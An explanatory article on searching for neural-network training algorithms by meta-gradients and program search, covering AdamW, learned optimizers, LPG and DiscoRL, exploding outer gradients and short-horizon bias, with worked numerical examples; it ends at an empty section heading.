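# Program Search and Gradient-Based Search for Training Algorithms

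## What is a training algorithm, and how can a machine search for one?

A training algorithm, or update rule, is the procedure that turns data, gradients or rewards into changes to a model's parameters. People designed nearly all the rules that engineers use to train neural networks, through theory, experiment and trial and error. Since the late 1980s, a smaller line of research has tried to automate that work. The machine generates a rule, trains a model with it, measures the result, then generates another. Some researchers represent the rule as a neural network and train it with gradients. Others write it as a program and search by editing the code, either at random or, more recently, using changes suggested by a language model.

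### Gradient descent, momentum and AdamW

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Backpropagation computes all of these rates in one backward pass through the network, using the chain rule of calculus. Practitioners normally run it on a small random batch of examples, so the gradient at step $t$, written $g_t$, is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training data.

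Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. This rule stores no information about earlier steps and applies the same $\alpha$ to every parameter.

Momentum supplies the memory. It keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients, in which the older ones fade:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + \alpha\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - m_t$$

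With $\beta = 0.9$, a constant gradient builds up until the steps are ten times as long as under plain gradient descent. If the gradient flips sign at every step, the steps end up only about half as long. So the parameters pick up speed in directions where successive batches give gradients of the same sign, and much of the jitter cancels.

AdamW also gives each parameter its own step size. It tracks two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

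$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

The numerator $\hat m_t$ is momentum again and gives the direction. The denominator is the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with huge and tiny gradients move by comparable amounts. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the hats mark versions that correct for this. The $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. On the first step the fraction is plus or minus one, so every parameter moves by $\alpha$ (apart from weight decay) regardless of the size of its gradient. The last term, weight decay, pulls each parameter towards zero in proportion to its size,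 which is a common way to avoid fitting the training data too closely.

That last term, weight decay, is the "W" in AdamW, and its history shows how people improve such rules. Software libraries used to implement weight decay in Adam, AdamW's predecessor, by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty's gradient was then divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ with the rest of the gradient, so the decay was weakest for the parameters with the largest gradients. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) identified this problem and moved the decay outside the fraction, reporting a 15% relative improvement in test error on image recognition. The form above also multiplies the decay by $\alpha$, which the 2017 version does not. It is the form in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as the typical value for training large language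 models.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning has no list of right answers. An agent observes the state of an environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that may arrive long after the action that earned it. The policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, usually a network that gives each possible action a probability. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Since the full return is noisy and slow to arrive, most algorithms also train a value function $v(S)$, an estimate of the return to expect from state $S$, and use it to complete a return that they have only partly observed:

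$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n v(S_{t+n})$$

Bootstrapping fills in the remainder with the algorithm's own estimate, which reduces noise but introduces any errors in $v$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard hand-designed algorithm, adds a penalty that discourages any single update from changing the policy much.

In this setting, an update rule sets the target of learning as well as the step towards it. People have to choose $\gamma$, $n$ and other such settings, and Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, call these choices crucial to whether training works at all. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, add that the field often borrows algorithms from supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that were not designed for an agent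 that changes its own data as it learns. There is probably more room to improve the update rule here than in ordinary training, which helps explain why searches so often target this setting.

### An inner loop, an outer loop and a score

All of these rules have a common shape. With $U$ for the rule and $\phi$ for whatever adjustable numbers it contains,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U(g_t, \dots;\, \phi)$$

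For plain gradient descent, $U$ is $\alpha g_t$ and $\phi$ is the single number $\alpha$. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaces $U$ with a neural network, so $\phi$ becomes that network's weights. This kind of rule for updating other networks' weights is called a learned optimizer.

The inner loop is one training run of a model under a fixed rule, which updates $\theta$ for some number of steps and produces a trained model. The outer loop searches over rules. It runs the inner loop with a candidate rule, scores the result, and changes the rule to try to raise the score. The automatic test that produces the score is the evaluator. In AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, the user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), so a person still decides what counts as better.

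The choice of score affects which rule the search finds. Metz and colleagues scored their optimizer by the training loss at the end of the run. This gave lower final losses than the more usual score, the average loss over the run, but the resulting rule sometimes lets the loss stall or climb partway through, because the score did not penalise this. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, instead used accuracy on held-out images, which favours rules whose models also do well on data outside the training set.

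Scoring a candidate requires a training run, and a search may need thousands of them. Researchers therefore usually use proxy tasks, which are small, fast training problems that stand in for the real one. Bello and colleagues, for example, trained a two-layer image network for five passes through the data, generally in under ten minutes. Researchers hope that a rule that wins on the proxy will also win on the full-size problem. If scores keep rising on the proxies while results on larger or different tasks get worse, the search is meta-overfitting.

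The outer loop uses only the score, so the search can keep a better rule even if nobody knows why it is better. This differs from how Loshchilov and Hutter found AdamW.

### Representation and search signal

Goldie and colleagues distinguish the learned algorithm from the method that learns it. They complain that the literature has mostly compared new algorithms with hand-made ones and seldom compared the methods with each other. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, draws a similar distinction using three independent axes: what the search changes, how it searches, and what objective, or score, it optimizes. The first two are easy to confuse because, in practice, certain choices of what to change tend to come with certain ways of searching.

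The "what" is the representation of the rule. A black-box rule is a set of network weights: gradients go in, steps come out, and nobody can read the arithmetic in between as a formula. A symbolic rule is a formula or a short program. AdamW, without its start-up corrections and $\epsilon$, fits in three lines:

```
m = 0.9*m + 0.1*g
v = 0.999*v + 0.001*g*g
w = w - lr*(m/sqrt(v) + 0.1*w)
```

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) argues that a symbolic rule can be easier to interpret and to transfer to new tasks than one made of numerical coefficients.

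A machine searching for a training algorithm needs a signal to guide it from one candidate to the next. Four signals matter most. A meta-gradient is the derivative of the result of training with respect to the training rule's parameters, and it gives the direction in which to move each parameter. Evolution strategies estimate such a direction without backpropagation, by repeatedly adding random noise to the parameters and comparing the scores. Random edits change part of the program without predicting what will help, and selection keeps the changes that score well. A language model can also write the edits, using what it learned in training about code and mathematics.

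Why not use meta-gradients for everything? They need something to differentiate. Take the smallest case, a rule whose only adjustable number is the learning rate. After one step of gradient descent the parameters are $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL(\theta')}{d\alpha} = -\nabla L(\theta') \cdot g$$

If the new gradient points in roughly the same direction as the old one, this derivative is negative. A slightly larger $\alpha$ would have lowered the loss further, so the outer loop should raise $\alpha$. If a network with thousands of weights replaces $\alpha$ and computes the step, the same calculation works for each weight, provided that the operations in between are smooth. Xu and colleagues write the general case as the product of how the score changes with the updated parameters and how the updated parameters change with the rule.

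Suppose we replace `sqrt` with `exp` in the AdamW program. While gradients are small, `v` is close to zero and `exp(v)` is close to 1, so the division has almost no effect and AdamW becomes close to plain momentum with decay. A derivative is the change in the score divided by the change in the rule, as the change in the rule shrinks towards zero. This change can't shrink, because no program lies a tenth of the way from `sqrt` to `exp`. To learn how the swap affects the score, we have to make it and run the inner loop again. Evolution strategies don't help either, since there is no number to add noise to.

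A partial workaround is to use the mixture `(1-c)*sqrt(v) + c*exp(v)`, which can be differentiated with respect to `c`. But the mixture covers only operations listed beforehand, and rounding `c` to 0 or 1 at the end may worsen the score. The constants in a program, such as 0.9 and 0.999, are ordinary numbers, so a search could adjust them by following a gradient. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, nonetheless changed the constants at random too, for instance by multiplying one by $2^a$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution.

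### Where the searches came from

In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learning system should work on every problem at two or more levels. It should solve the problem, improve its strategies for solving it, improve how it makes those improvements, and so on. Computers at the time were far too small to test this properly. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) tried something more modest. In earlier work they had fixed the form of a learning rule and tuned its parameters. Now they also searched for the form, using genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination. The best rule they found resembled backpropagation with the derivative term cubed. It beat backpropagation on their set of tasks, though the network it trained had only four neurons.

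Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) brought gradient-based search to modern networks in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their rule was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They trained it by backpropagating through stretches of the inner loop, using Adam for the outer loop. When training a small network to read handwritten digits, the learned rule beat hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. It still beat them when the digit-reading network had twice as many hidden units, or two hidden layers instead of one. It failed when they switched that network's activation function, the simple nonlinearity inside each unit, from a sigmoid to the now more common ReLU.

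A year later Bello and colleagues returned to formulas, partly because an equation is easy to apply to a new problem. They trained a second network, the controller, to write update equations symbol by symbol, and rewarded it according to the accuracy each equation achieved. One resulting equation, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by $e$ when its sign agrees with that of its running average and divides it by $e$ when the signs disagree. A gradient guides this search over formulas by improving the controller, but it never passes through the formulas themselves. Chen and colleagues later objected that the set of components was too restrictive. The running average was a predefined component, so the search could not change how the rule computed it.

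The later systems fit the same scheme:

- DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, present, holds a reinforcement-learning rule in network weights and improves it by meta-gradients.
- VeLO, the learned optimizer of Metz and colleagues, is also a network, but evolution strategies guide the search.
- AutoML-Zero, from Real and colleagues, evolves whole learning programs by random edits, starting from empty ones.
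- Lion is a short optimizer program that Chen and colleagues reached by random edits, starting from AdamW.
- AlphaEvolve searches over programs of many kinds, with language models proposing the edits, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes.

| What guides the search | Rule as network weights | Rule as formula or program |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradients | Andrychowicz and colleagues; DiscoRL | Xu and colleagues (constants only) |
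| Evolution strategies | VeLO | |
| Random edits | | Bengio and colleagues; AutoML-Zero; Lion |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | | Bello and colleagues |
| Language model | | AlphaEvolve |

Most entries are where we would expect from the argument about derivatives. The exception, at the top right, is the work of Xu and colleagues, who kept a return formula that people had written and used meta-gradients to adjust only the numbers in it, such as $\gamma$. A rule can also move to another column after the search. Goldie and colleagues give the example of Learned Policy Optimisation, a network that replaces part of PPO and that its discoverers later distilled by hand into a formula.

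## How do meta-gradients discover a learning rule?

A training rule affects the final score through every update of the training run. If we change the rule slightly, the first update produces slightly different weights, the second starts from those weights, and the differences carry through to the end of the run. A meta-gradient adds up all of these effects using the chain rule.

### The chain rule through many updates

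Suppose a rule $U$ with adjustable numbers $\phi$ makes $K$ updates, starting from parameters $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - U(\theta_k;\,\phi)$$

The score is the loss at the end, $L(\theta_K)$. It depends on $\phi$ only through $\theta_K$, so

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} = \nabla L(\theta_K)^\top D_K, \qquad D_k = \frac{d\theta_k}{d\phi}$$

Here $D_k$ is the shift in the parameters after $k$ updates per unit of change in $\phi$. It starts at zero, because the rule has not yet touched $\theta_0$. Differentiating the update gives each $D$ from the one before:

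$$D_{k+1} = \left(I - \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta_k}\right) D_k \;-\; \frac{\partial U}{\partial \phi}$$

The last term is the direct effect of $\phi$ on the current update. The term before it carries forward the shift from earlier updates, adjusted because the rule computes a different step from a different starting point. In plain gradient descent $U$ is $\alpha g$, so $\partial U/\partial\theta$ is $\alpha$ times the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is why people describe meta-gradients as gradients of gradients. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian et al., 2025) derives the same recursion but also accounts for the optimizer's memory. If the inner loop uses Adam, a change in $\phi$ also alters Adam's running averages, which alter later steps.

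A one-parameter model shows the whole calculation. Let the loss be $w^2/2$, whose gradient is simply $w$. Start at $w=1$ and take two steps of gradient descent with learning rate $a$, the only adjustable number in the rule. Each step multiplies $w$ by $1-a$, so the final loss is $(1-a)^4/2$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-2(1-a)^3$. The recursion should give the same answer. At $a = 0.1$ it runs as follows:

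| Updates so far | $w$ | $D = dw/da$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$ |
| 2 | 0.81 | $0.9 \times (-1) - 0.9 = -1.8$ |

The final loss is $0.81^2/2 = 0.328$. Its gradient with respect to the final $w$ is 0.81, and $0.81 \times (-1.8) = -1.458$, which agrees with the formula. The derivative is negative, so one outer step of size 0.1 raises $a$ from 0.1 to $0.1 + 0.1458 \approx 0.246$. Repeating the two inner steps from $w=1$ with the new rate gives a loss of 0.162, about half the original. Another outer step raises $a$ to 0.332 and lowers the loss to 0.100. With more outer steps, $a$ slowly approaches 1, where a single inner step reaches the minimum.

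We can also compute the sum backwards, starting from the gradient at the end, 0.81. The second update contributes $-0.81 \times 0.9 = -0.729$. Passing back through that update multiplies the 0.81 by $1-a$, giving 0.729, and the first update then contributes $-0.729 \times 1$. The total is again $-1.458$, half of it from each update. Xu and colleagues, who tuned the discount factor $\gamma$ this way, replaced the matrix in front of $D_k$ with a single number between 0 and 1, because calculating the carried-forward term exactly requires a lot of computation in a large network. Setting that number to 0 counts only the latest update, which in the example would give $-0.729$.

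### Why the calculation runs backwards

Working forwards and working backwards take the same amount of computation when the rule has one adjustable number. If the rule were a neural network, $D_k$ would have a row for every parameter of the model and a column for every weight of the rule. Working forwards then takes computation proportional to the product of those two counts, according to Kemaev and colleagues, while working backwards takes about as much as computing the inner and outer losses. But the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every update, so the computer has to keep them all in memory or recompute some of them.

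The usual compromise is checkpointing, which saves the model's parameters and the optimizer's state at each update, discards everything else, and recomputes it when the backward pass needs it. Storage still grows with the number of updates, but much more slowly. Kemaev and colleagues found another way to save memory. At each update the backward pass multiplies a vector by the Hessian, and standard code does this by backpropagating through backpropagation, which stores the intermediate results of the inner pass. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying from the other side gives the same result, and the code can compute that product by running forwards through the inner backward pass without storing its intermediate results. In tests on language models of 57 to 306 million parameters, this change cut working memory by about 75% in 80% of the configurations. DiscoRL uses this method together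 with checkpointing.

### When the score comes from a game

So far the score has been a loss, which we can differentiate directly. In reinforcement learning it is the return, and the return comes out of an environment such as a video game. Nobody has a derivative for the game. The way around this is the policy gradient, a standard estimate that needs only the derivative of the agent's own action probabilities:

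$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the outcome was after that action than the agent's average outcome in that state. Following this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. To get the meta-gradient, we calculate this gradient for the agent after $K$ updates and multiply it by $D_K$, as before. The environment supplies rewards and observations, but we never have to differentiate through it.

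Xu and colleagues calculate the two factors on different stretches of experience. They update the agent on one stretch and use a later one to test whether the update helped, which is a form of cross-validation. They also keep the discount factor in the outer score fixed while the inner one changes, because otherwise the search could raise the score by changing what the score measures.

The outer loop therefore contains a human-designed reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when the aim is to discover a new one. The discovered rule can still be better than the human-designed one. The outer algorithm only has to estimate whether a change to the rule helped, and it can average its estimates over many agents and a long search, whereas the discovered rule has to train a single agent from that agent's own experience.

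### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tried to discover the return formula itself, including what the agent should predict, rather than just tune the numbers in it. In its system, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an agent outputs its policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning. The rule is a recurrent network that runs backwards over 20 steps of experience. At each step it takes in the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states. It outputs a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower that action's probability, and a target for $y$. The outer loop backpropagated through five agent updates at a time, averaging over 960 agents in small grid worlds and in chains of states where the first action decides a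 reward at the end. The resulting rule outperformed advantage actor-critic (A2C), the hand-designed algorithm that drove the outer loop, on most of these training environments. Agents then trained with LPG on 57 Atari games beat human scores on 14 of them, though LPG was still behind A2C on Atari overall.

The LPG paper also tested a variant, LPG-V, which was given a conventional value function and had to discover only the policy update. Its search was stable without any of the extra penalties that LPG needed, but it found a clearly worse rule. LPG's search was harder because it also had to discover what $y$ should represent, and $y$ has no effect on behaviour at the start. It affects behaviour only if the rule network uses it to adjust the policy, and using it helps only if $y$ already carries useful information.

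### What a DiscoRL agent predicts

Five of LPG's seven authors are also among the authors of *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the 2025 *Nature* paper in which Oh and colleagues present DiscoRL. The new system keeps the basic arrangement but gives the agent more to output:

- the policy $\pi(s)$;
- $y(s)$, a vector that depends on the state and has no preset meaning;
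- $z(s,a)$, a vector that depends on the state and an action, also with no preset meaning;
- $q(s,a)$, an ordinary action value, meaning the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $p(s,a)$, a prediction of the agent's own policy one step later.

The open vector $y$ takes the same kind of input as a state-value function, and $z$ takes the same kind as an action-value function, so the search could reinvent either function. It doesn't have to, because people already supply $q$. Supplying $q$ is a retreat from LPG's attempt to do without a value function, but it leaves $y$ and $z$ free to hold something else. They have plenty of room. In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale rerun of the discovery procedure using the released DiscoRL code, an agent's prediction vector has 600 numbers.

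### From targets to an update

The learning rule is the meta-network. Its core is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it overwrites. The LSTM runs backwards along a stretch of the agent's experience and takes in the actions, rewards, episode endings and the agent's own outputs. Running backwards makes sense because each return is calculated from the one after it, so a single pass from the end can compute them all. The LSTM can do a similar calculation or a quite different one, depending on its weights. The meta-network never takes in the screen image, so the same meta-network can train agents with different observations and network designs.

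For each step the meta-network outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent's loss measures how far its outputs are from them:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\right]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The agent turns $y$ and $z$ into distributions too. The auxiliary loss $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$ toward targets defined by hand. The target for $q$ comes from Retrace, a formula for estimating returns from experience gathered under an older policy. DiscoRL needs such a formula because its agents learn mostly from replayed experience. In Gaspard's rerun, each update uses 96 stretches of 28 steps, and only 10 of those stretches are new.

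The agent's $q$ output is also a distribution. In the released rule, Disco103, it covers 601 points from $-300$ to 300 on a compressed scale (Luo, 2026, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*). A target of 2.3 puts a weight of 0.7 on the point at 2 and 0.3 on the point at 3, so that the average is 2.3. The agent can then learn values with the same kind of loss as its other outputs.

The outer gradient can pass through the agent's update because the update changes smoothly with the target, and the target changes smoothly with the meta-network's weights. For example, suppose an agent has two actions with probability 0.5 each, computed from one raw score per action, and the meta-network outputs a target of 0.8 and 0.2. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target, here $-0.3$ and $+0.3$, so gradient descent raises the first score and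 lowers the second. If the target were 0.81 and 0.19, the derivatives would be $-0.31$ and $+0.31$. The agent treats the target as a constant when it updates itself, but the outer loop differentiates through it.

The meta-network also has a memory that carries over from one agent update to the next, so the targets can depend on how training has gone so far. Luo tested this memory's effect by resetting it to zero after every update and leaving the rest of Disco103 unchanged. The test game was Catch, in which the player moves a paddle under a falling ball, with all rewards multiplied by a constant. The intact rule trained good agents for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, but with the memory reset it did so only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. At least in this small game, the memory lets the rule work with very small rewards.

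### Twenty updates at a time

An agent's training run, called its lifetime, is far too long to backpropagate through in full. DiscoRL backpropagates through a sliding window of 20 agent updates. After the agent makes these updates, DiscoRL measures its performance on new experience and uses the chain rule to compute gradients back through the updates to the meta-network's weights. The window then moves along the same lifetime. Memory limits the window's length, and truncating backpropagation biases the search towards changes that improve performance quickly.

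A window of one update would miss nearly all of the effect that a new target for $y$ has on the agent's behavior, because of the same delay that made LPG hard to train. The new target changes $y$ in the current update. The changed $y$ then enters the meta-network as an input and may alter the policy target in a later update. The agent's behavior changes only after that. LPG's window of five updates gave the effect some time to appear, and DiscoRL uses a window of 20.

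Hundreds of agents share one meta-network, and each agent plays in its own environment. Each has its own parameters and produces its own meta-gradient, and the outer loop combines these meta-gradients into one update to the shared rule. Gaspard reports that DiscoRL gives agents lifetimes of 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps and replaces each agent with an untrained one when its lifetime ends. Without these restarts, all the agents would soon be experienced, and the search would no longer get evidence about how to teach a beginner. The restarts also favour rules that teach quickly, because an agent that learns slowly earns little reward before its lifetime ends.

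### Keeping the search stable

A randomly initialised meta-network produces random updates, which tend to ruin an agent. Oh and colleagues found with LPG that agents could diverge early in the search or settle on a single action in every state, after which the meta-gradients exploded. They restarted any agent whose policy had become completely deterministic, and they penalised overconfident predictions and large targets in the outer objective. Removing either kind of penalty tended to make the search very unstable.

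DiscoRL has similar terms. One rewards the meta-network for keeping $y$ and $z$ spread out, so that the predictions do not collapse early onto a single value. Another penalises policy targets that are far from a slowly moving average of the agent's recent policy. This penalty resembles PPO's hand-designed restraint on policy changes, but it acts on the rule during the search and is not part of the agent's loss.

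Reward sizes also differ greatly between environments, and so do the resulting meta-gradients. Suppose one agent's meta-gradient for a weight is $+100$ and another's is $-1$. In a plain average, the first would almost entirely outweigh the second. DiscoRL rescales the advantages to a common range, then passes each agent's meta-gradient through its own copy of Adam before averaging. Adam evens out gradient sizes, so the two agents would contribute roughly one unit each in opposite directions and cancel. Gaspard followed the same procedure but first capped the length of each agent's meta-gradient at 1. LPG had dealt with the problem less directly, by searching for a suitable learning rate for each environment while the rule was still changing.

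The outer loop also trains its own value function to estimate the advantages. The agents never use this function, so after the search, researchers can discard it with the rest of the outer loop and keep only the meta-network. The meta-network's weights are then fixed, and it trains new agents without further meta-gradients.

### Atari scores and ablations

Gaspard's experiment compares the same meta-network before and after the search, which helps show whether the meta-gradients are responsible for the rule's performance. The search used 32 small agents at a time and sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Gaspard then froze the rule and trained fresh agents on the same games for 4 million steps each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of DQN (deep Q-network, a hand-designed algorithm), the untrained meta-network scored within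 0.01 of 0. After the search, the rule averaged between 0.88 and 0.98 on Gaspard's three groups of games. This was a single discovery run, and DQN scored higher on all sixteen games. Still, the improvement over the untrained meta-network is too large to be explained by chance differences between the agents' random seeds.

Oh and colleagues ran the search at a far larger scale. Their rule, Disco57, is named after the 57 Atari games on which they discovered it. The *Nature* paper reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier rule. The researchers rescaled each game's score so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, then averaged the middle half of the results. The typical agent was therefore nearly fourteen times as far above random play as the human was. Such scores are possible because many Atari games let a good player keep collecting points almost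 indefinitely.

The agents that achieved this Atari score started from scratch, so the rule did not supply them with finished strategies. But the search had tuned the rule to do well on these same games, whereas people designed most of the competing rules with less direct tuning to them. The score is therefore closer to a training score than a test score. Disco57 also performed well on benchmarks that were not used during discovery, which is better evidence that the rule generalizes.

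In the paper's ablations, the team repeated the search with parts of the system removed. Without the value function $q$, the search produced a rule that scored lower on Atari, so DiscoRL's success depended partly on a central idea of reinforcement learning that was built in from the start. Without $y$ and $z$, the discovered rule was also weaker, even though it still had $q$. The search had therefore found predictions that add something to an ordinary value function, as the comparison between LPG and LPG-V had suggested on a much smaller scale.

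The predictions $y$ and $z$ could help in two ways. The meta-network may use them as information when it sets the policy target, as hand-designed algorithms use a value function. Or learning to predict them may improve the features on which the policy relies, because all of an agent's outputs share most of one network. Removing $y$ and $z$ takes away both possible benefits, so the lower score shows that the discovered predictions help but doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers have to look at what $y$ and $z$ contain and how changing them affects the policy targets.

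## Where does the outer gradient fail, and what replaces it?

A meta-gradient tracks the effect of a small change in the rule through every update of the training run, and each update multiplies that effect by a matrix. DiscoRL limits the number of matrices by using a window of 20 updates. But a full training run has thousands of updates, and the product of that many matrices can become so large or so small that the gradient is useless for the search.

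### A long product of Jacobians

Write $J_k = I - \partial U/\partial\theta_k$ for the matrix at update $k$. It is the Jacobian of the update, meaning the derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones. Unrolling the recursion for $D_K$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{d\phi} = -\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} J_{K-1}\,J_{K-2}\cdots J_{k+1}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial\phi}\bigg|_{k}$$

The effect of $\phi$ on the first update passes through $K-1$ Jacobians before it reaches the score. If the Jacobians keep stretching some direction, the contribution along that direction grows exponentially with the length of the run. If they shrink every direction, the early updates contribute almost nothing to the outer gradient.

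The outer gradient can explode or vanish even on the one-parameter loss $w^2/2$. Gradient descent with learning rate $a$ multiplies $w$ by $1-a$ at each step. At $a=2.1$ the factor is $-1.1$, so each step jumps over the minimum and lands slightly farther away on the other side. A hundred steps multiply the error by $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Starting from $w=1$, the loss after those hundred steps is $(1-a)^{200}/2$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-100(1-a)^{199}$, which is about 17 billion. At $a=1.9$ the factor is $-0.9$, and the same derivative is about 0.00000008. Both derivatives are exact and have the correct sign for lowering $a$, but no single outer learning rate suits both.

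In a neural network, even the sign of the outer gradient becomes unreliable. The curvature of the loss varies, so a tiny change in the training rule can send training into a region where later updates behave differently. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) identified this as chaos and traced it to the eigenvalues of the Jacobians, the factors by which a matrix stretches particular directions. They found the same failure in simulated robots, packings of disks and learned optimizers.

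In one experiment, a learned optimizer trained a small digit-reading network on a fixed batch of images, so nothing was random. The researchers shifted the optimizer's weights along one direction and measured the score. With few updates, the score varied smoothly, but with more updates, parts of the curve became jagged. The variance of the outer gradient grew exponentially at some weight settings and only modestly at others. The researchers had picked this direction from ten candidates to show the problem clearly, and many random directions were flat, so an outer gradient can work for a while before the search reaches a bad region. A very small learning rate in the inner loop would prevent the explosion, but the researchers note that optimization tends to move towards unstable regions anyway.

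### Cheaper gradients can still explode

The other obstacle is memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed for naive backpropagation at terabytes, even for a toy digit-reading task. Checkpointing greatly reduces this, and the mixed-mode differentiation of Kemaev and colleagues reduces it further. In the best cases, their method cut working memory more than tenfold and shortened each outer step by up to 25%. The memory saving grows with the number of layers, because standard code keeps a buffer for every block of layers and the new method needs only one.

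The checkpoints still take up memory, though, and the main tests of mixed-mode differentiation used only two, four or eight inner updates. The method also computes the same gradient as before, just with fewer resources, so it does not prevent the gradient from exploding.

Engstrom and colleagues computed exact meta-gradients through much longer runs, with thousands of updates. Their algorithm saves a few states spread across the run and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one. For 1,024 updates, the setting that uses the least memory keeps roughly 20 states and runs the training eleven times. But for ordinary training procedures, the meta-gradients were often infinite.

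They solved this by changing the training procedure until the score responded smoothly to its settings. To test for smoothness, they ran training at three nearby settings and checked how much the slope changed between them. With a smoother procedure, meta-gradients found a learning-rate schedule for an image classifier as good as one from grid search, and improved the choice of training data for much larger models. Outer gradients through long training runs can therefore be useful, but these searches adjusted settings around a known optimizer. When the search changes the update rule itself, each new version can make training unstable again.

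### The short-horizon bias

Most researchers have truncated the outer gradient calculation to a short window of updates, as in LPG and DiscoRL. This keeps the product of Jacobians short, but it drops the terms that connect an early update to a much later result.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, worked out how this affects the learning rate. Their model problem is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. Suppose a version has just two parameters. The steep one has curvature 1, and the position of its minimum has noise of variance 1. At a learning rate of 1, this parameter jumps around its minimum and adds 0.5 to the expected loss, excluding the part that no optimizer can remove. The shallow parameter has curvature 0.01 and starts 10 units from its minimum, which adds another 0.5.

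| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 from the start | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 30 steps | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Lowering the learning rate immediately reduces the steep parameter's fluctuations, so it looks better in a ten-step test. But the shallow parameter then hardly moves, and after 250 steps the loss is ten times what it would have been if the rate had been cut late. The effect requires both noise and unequal curvatures. Without noise, the steep parameter would settle at a rate of 1, and with equal curvatures, there would be no slow direction for the lower rate to hold back.

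In Wu and colleagues' own problem, with 1,000 parameters and 250 steps, choosing the learning rate and momentum to minimize the loss one step ahead gave a final loss of 63.86. Optimizing the whole schedule for the final loss gave 4.25. They then fitted schedules for a digit-reading network using windows of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule from the 100-step window left a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule from the 20,000-step window, though the gap in classification errors was smaller. Reusing a single batch within each window removed the noise during the search, but the search then produced learning rates so large that training became unstable.

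Learned optimizers have the same problem, since a network can encode a learning-rate schedule even if none of its parameters is explicitly a learning rate. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) reported that short truncations gave strongly biased gradients and long ones gave exploding gradients. They addressed this by combining backpropagation with evolution strategies, and later work often dropped the backpropagation.

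### Estimating the direction from scores

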